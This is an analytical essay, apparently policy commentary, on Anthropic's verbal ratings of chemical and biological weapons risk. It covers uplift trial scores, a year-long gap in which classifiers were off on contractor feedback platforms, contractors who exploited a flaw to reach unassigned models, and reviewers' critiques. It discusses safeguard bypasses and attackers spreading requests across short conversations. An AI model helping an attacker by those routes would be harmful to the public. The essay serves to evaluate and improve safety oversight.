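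The evidence behind the rating is more specific than the rating itself. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, and every plan contained critical failures. Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, scored 0.912 on a long virology task, above the company's threshold of 0.8. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6.

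These results suggest that an unguarded model could give real help, so the low rating depends heavily on the safeguards. As evidence for the safeguards, Anthropic cited its reward program, which had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, and said it had found no publicly known universal jailbreak. This is reasonable evidence that bypasses were hard. But a score for a written plan isn't the probability that someone will be killed, nor can the number of attackers be inferred from the number of participants in the reward program. Anthropic cited Righetti's model of bioterrorism but gave no probability of its own.

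A reader therefore can't compare the rating with a British limit on industrial accidents, California's 50-death definition or a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The ratings within Anthropic's report are also hard to compare. The company rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", but it expected such weapons to do more damage and was less sure of its judgment, so the different word could reflect severity, probability or doubt.

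The rating also does not show change over time. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds and assessments, the company used the same phrase for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi describes the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth. Better safeguards may have offset the whole increase, or the risk may have grown several times over and still fit the phrase.

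### 133 million exchanges without classifiers

One condition behind the February rating turned out to be false. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not blocked anything on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

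| Unit | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Per query | 133 million exchanges |
| Per person | About 50,000 people, with an average of 2,660 exchanges each |
| Per year | Eleven months, a rate of about 145 million exchanges a year |

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

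Counting by query can make the gap look enormous or trivial. The invented service handles 133 million queries in about three hours, and if one in a million were prohibited, that would be only 133. Someone could also apply the rule for clean tests and claim a misuse rate below 1 in 44 million queries. The same rule applied to people gives a limit of only 1 in 17,000, even assuming the search would have caught every case.

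Risk depends on the count of people, and above all on how many of them were determined attackers. If one of the invented service's 20 attackers had a contractor's account with no filters, that person's chance of a bypass would rise from 39% to 100%. Expected deaths would rise by about 60 a year, however many messages the other contractors sent.

There were probably very few such people. A group of 50,000 would produce a would-be attacker about once in 3,000 years, based on Righetti's central values for science and engineering graduates with a highly capable AI. But those values describe people in general, and an attacker could have applied for the job. Outside vendors did the hiring, and Anthropic said many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from people with basic technical training who want to make a known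 weapon. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects attackers to need sustained help. This is a good argument if each person had only a few conversations. But the average contractor had 2,660 exchanges, far more than the dozens of queries Anthropic thinks an attacker would need, and could have spread a project across many short conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, reports that Anthropic wants to keep users' data for 30 days because requests that look harmless individually can reveal a weapons project when viewed together. A search that grouped transcripts by person would therefore be more convincing than one that judged each separately.

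A smaller incident on the same platforms shows why the number of exchanges is a poor guide to risk. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, also with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. They were a tiny share of the 50,000, but they had already shown that they would break rules to get access. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

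Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It acknowledged that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms, and said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The new rating is compatible with the finding of no concerning misuse, because the review was about what these contractors did, while the rating also has to allow for gaps that nobody has found. In the template, a developer would make this change by correcting the condition that safeguards run on all traffic and widening the range.

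### What outside reviewers asked for

Outside reviewers can test some safety judgments much more easily than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". Independent reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it was unlikely to have reached CB-2 but objected to how the company had come to that conclusion.

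Their main complaint was that the decision depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, of whom only three had assessed help with chemical weapons. They asked Anthropic to recruit more. They also suspected that an automated test of RNA sequence design had underestimated the model, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model. They wanted Anthropic to give the model a larger computing budget, show how its score changed with the budget, or justify the existing limit.

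The reviewers also asked for new automated tests and for an outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. At a minimum, they wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind the decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for some other dangers, but had not disclosed any such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

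All of this would improve the evidence about what the model can do, but it would not supply the number of attackers, the period or the probability of a catastrophe. The reviewers didn't need those to judge a capability threshold, though they did need a stable definition of it, and Anthropic had recently changed the definition. The Next Web reports that CB-2 used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A model can therefore fall below the threshold because the definition changed, without being any less dangerous than before. Zvi considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm.

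Reviewers have found ratings in words harder to accept. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Even after seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating.

A review's value also depends on the reviewers' access and independence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms. A review of the contractor gap on the same terms could have checked Anthropic's reasoning, but not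 whether the search had missed anything.

### The case for ratings in words

There are reasonable arguments against giving numbers. A figure of 0.08% looks like a measurement, and people who quote it will probably drop the range. Anthropic said in February that it was hard to infer from its test results how much its models would help a real attacker, because it didn't know how skilled attackers were, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and its tests used safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly found that readers of several AI companies' biological risk evaluations didn't have enough information to tell what the reported performance meant, except on benchmarks with published example questions.

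Secrecy is another reason, since attackers could use a full account of the inputs to find where the defenses are weakest. Anthropic's February report lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, and one is entirely redacted.

Weak data is a reason to publish a wide range rather than a verbal rating, which hides how wide the range is. The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold details about particular weaknesses than to withhold the total risk estimate. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from an annual probability of 0.008% to 0.7%. A developer could publish that range and show the sensitive inputs to reviewers in private.

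A verbal rating can also combine the estimated level of risk with the uncertainty about it, which readers need to keep apart. When Anthropic raised its separate rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, it said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but it had become less certain. The change makes sense if the rating refers to a mean. If the invented service's central estimate stayed at 0.08% while the top of its 90% range rose from 10 to 30 times that figure, the mean would rise from about 0.2% to 0.7%. With numbers, a reader could see that the central estimate had not changed.

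Even simple errors are harder to spot when risk is stated in words rather than numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section described it as "very low". A reader could see that the two disagreed but had no calculation to check which was right.

The strongest objection to a rating without a unit is that nobody can test it. No number of years without an attack would prove "very low but not negligible" wrong, and a single attack might not either. An annual probability is only slightly easier to test. At 0.08% a year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is more than 99%, and at 0.008% it is higher still, so such a decade would hardly help anyone tell the two rates apart. The advantage of a probability is that people can compare it with a limit and check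 its inputs, such as how long a skilled red-teamer needs or whether the classifiers ran on all traffic.

People can also check Anthropic's 2025 forecast of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available, because it specified an event and a rate. In February, the company compared the forecast with its own record. It had said in advance that it would consider costly fixes if the forecast proved badly wrong.
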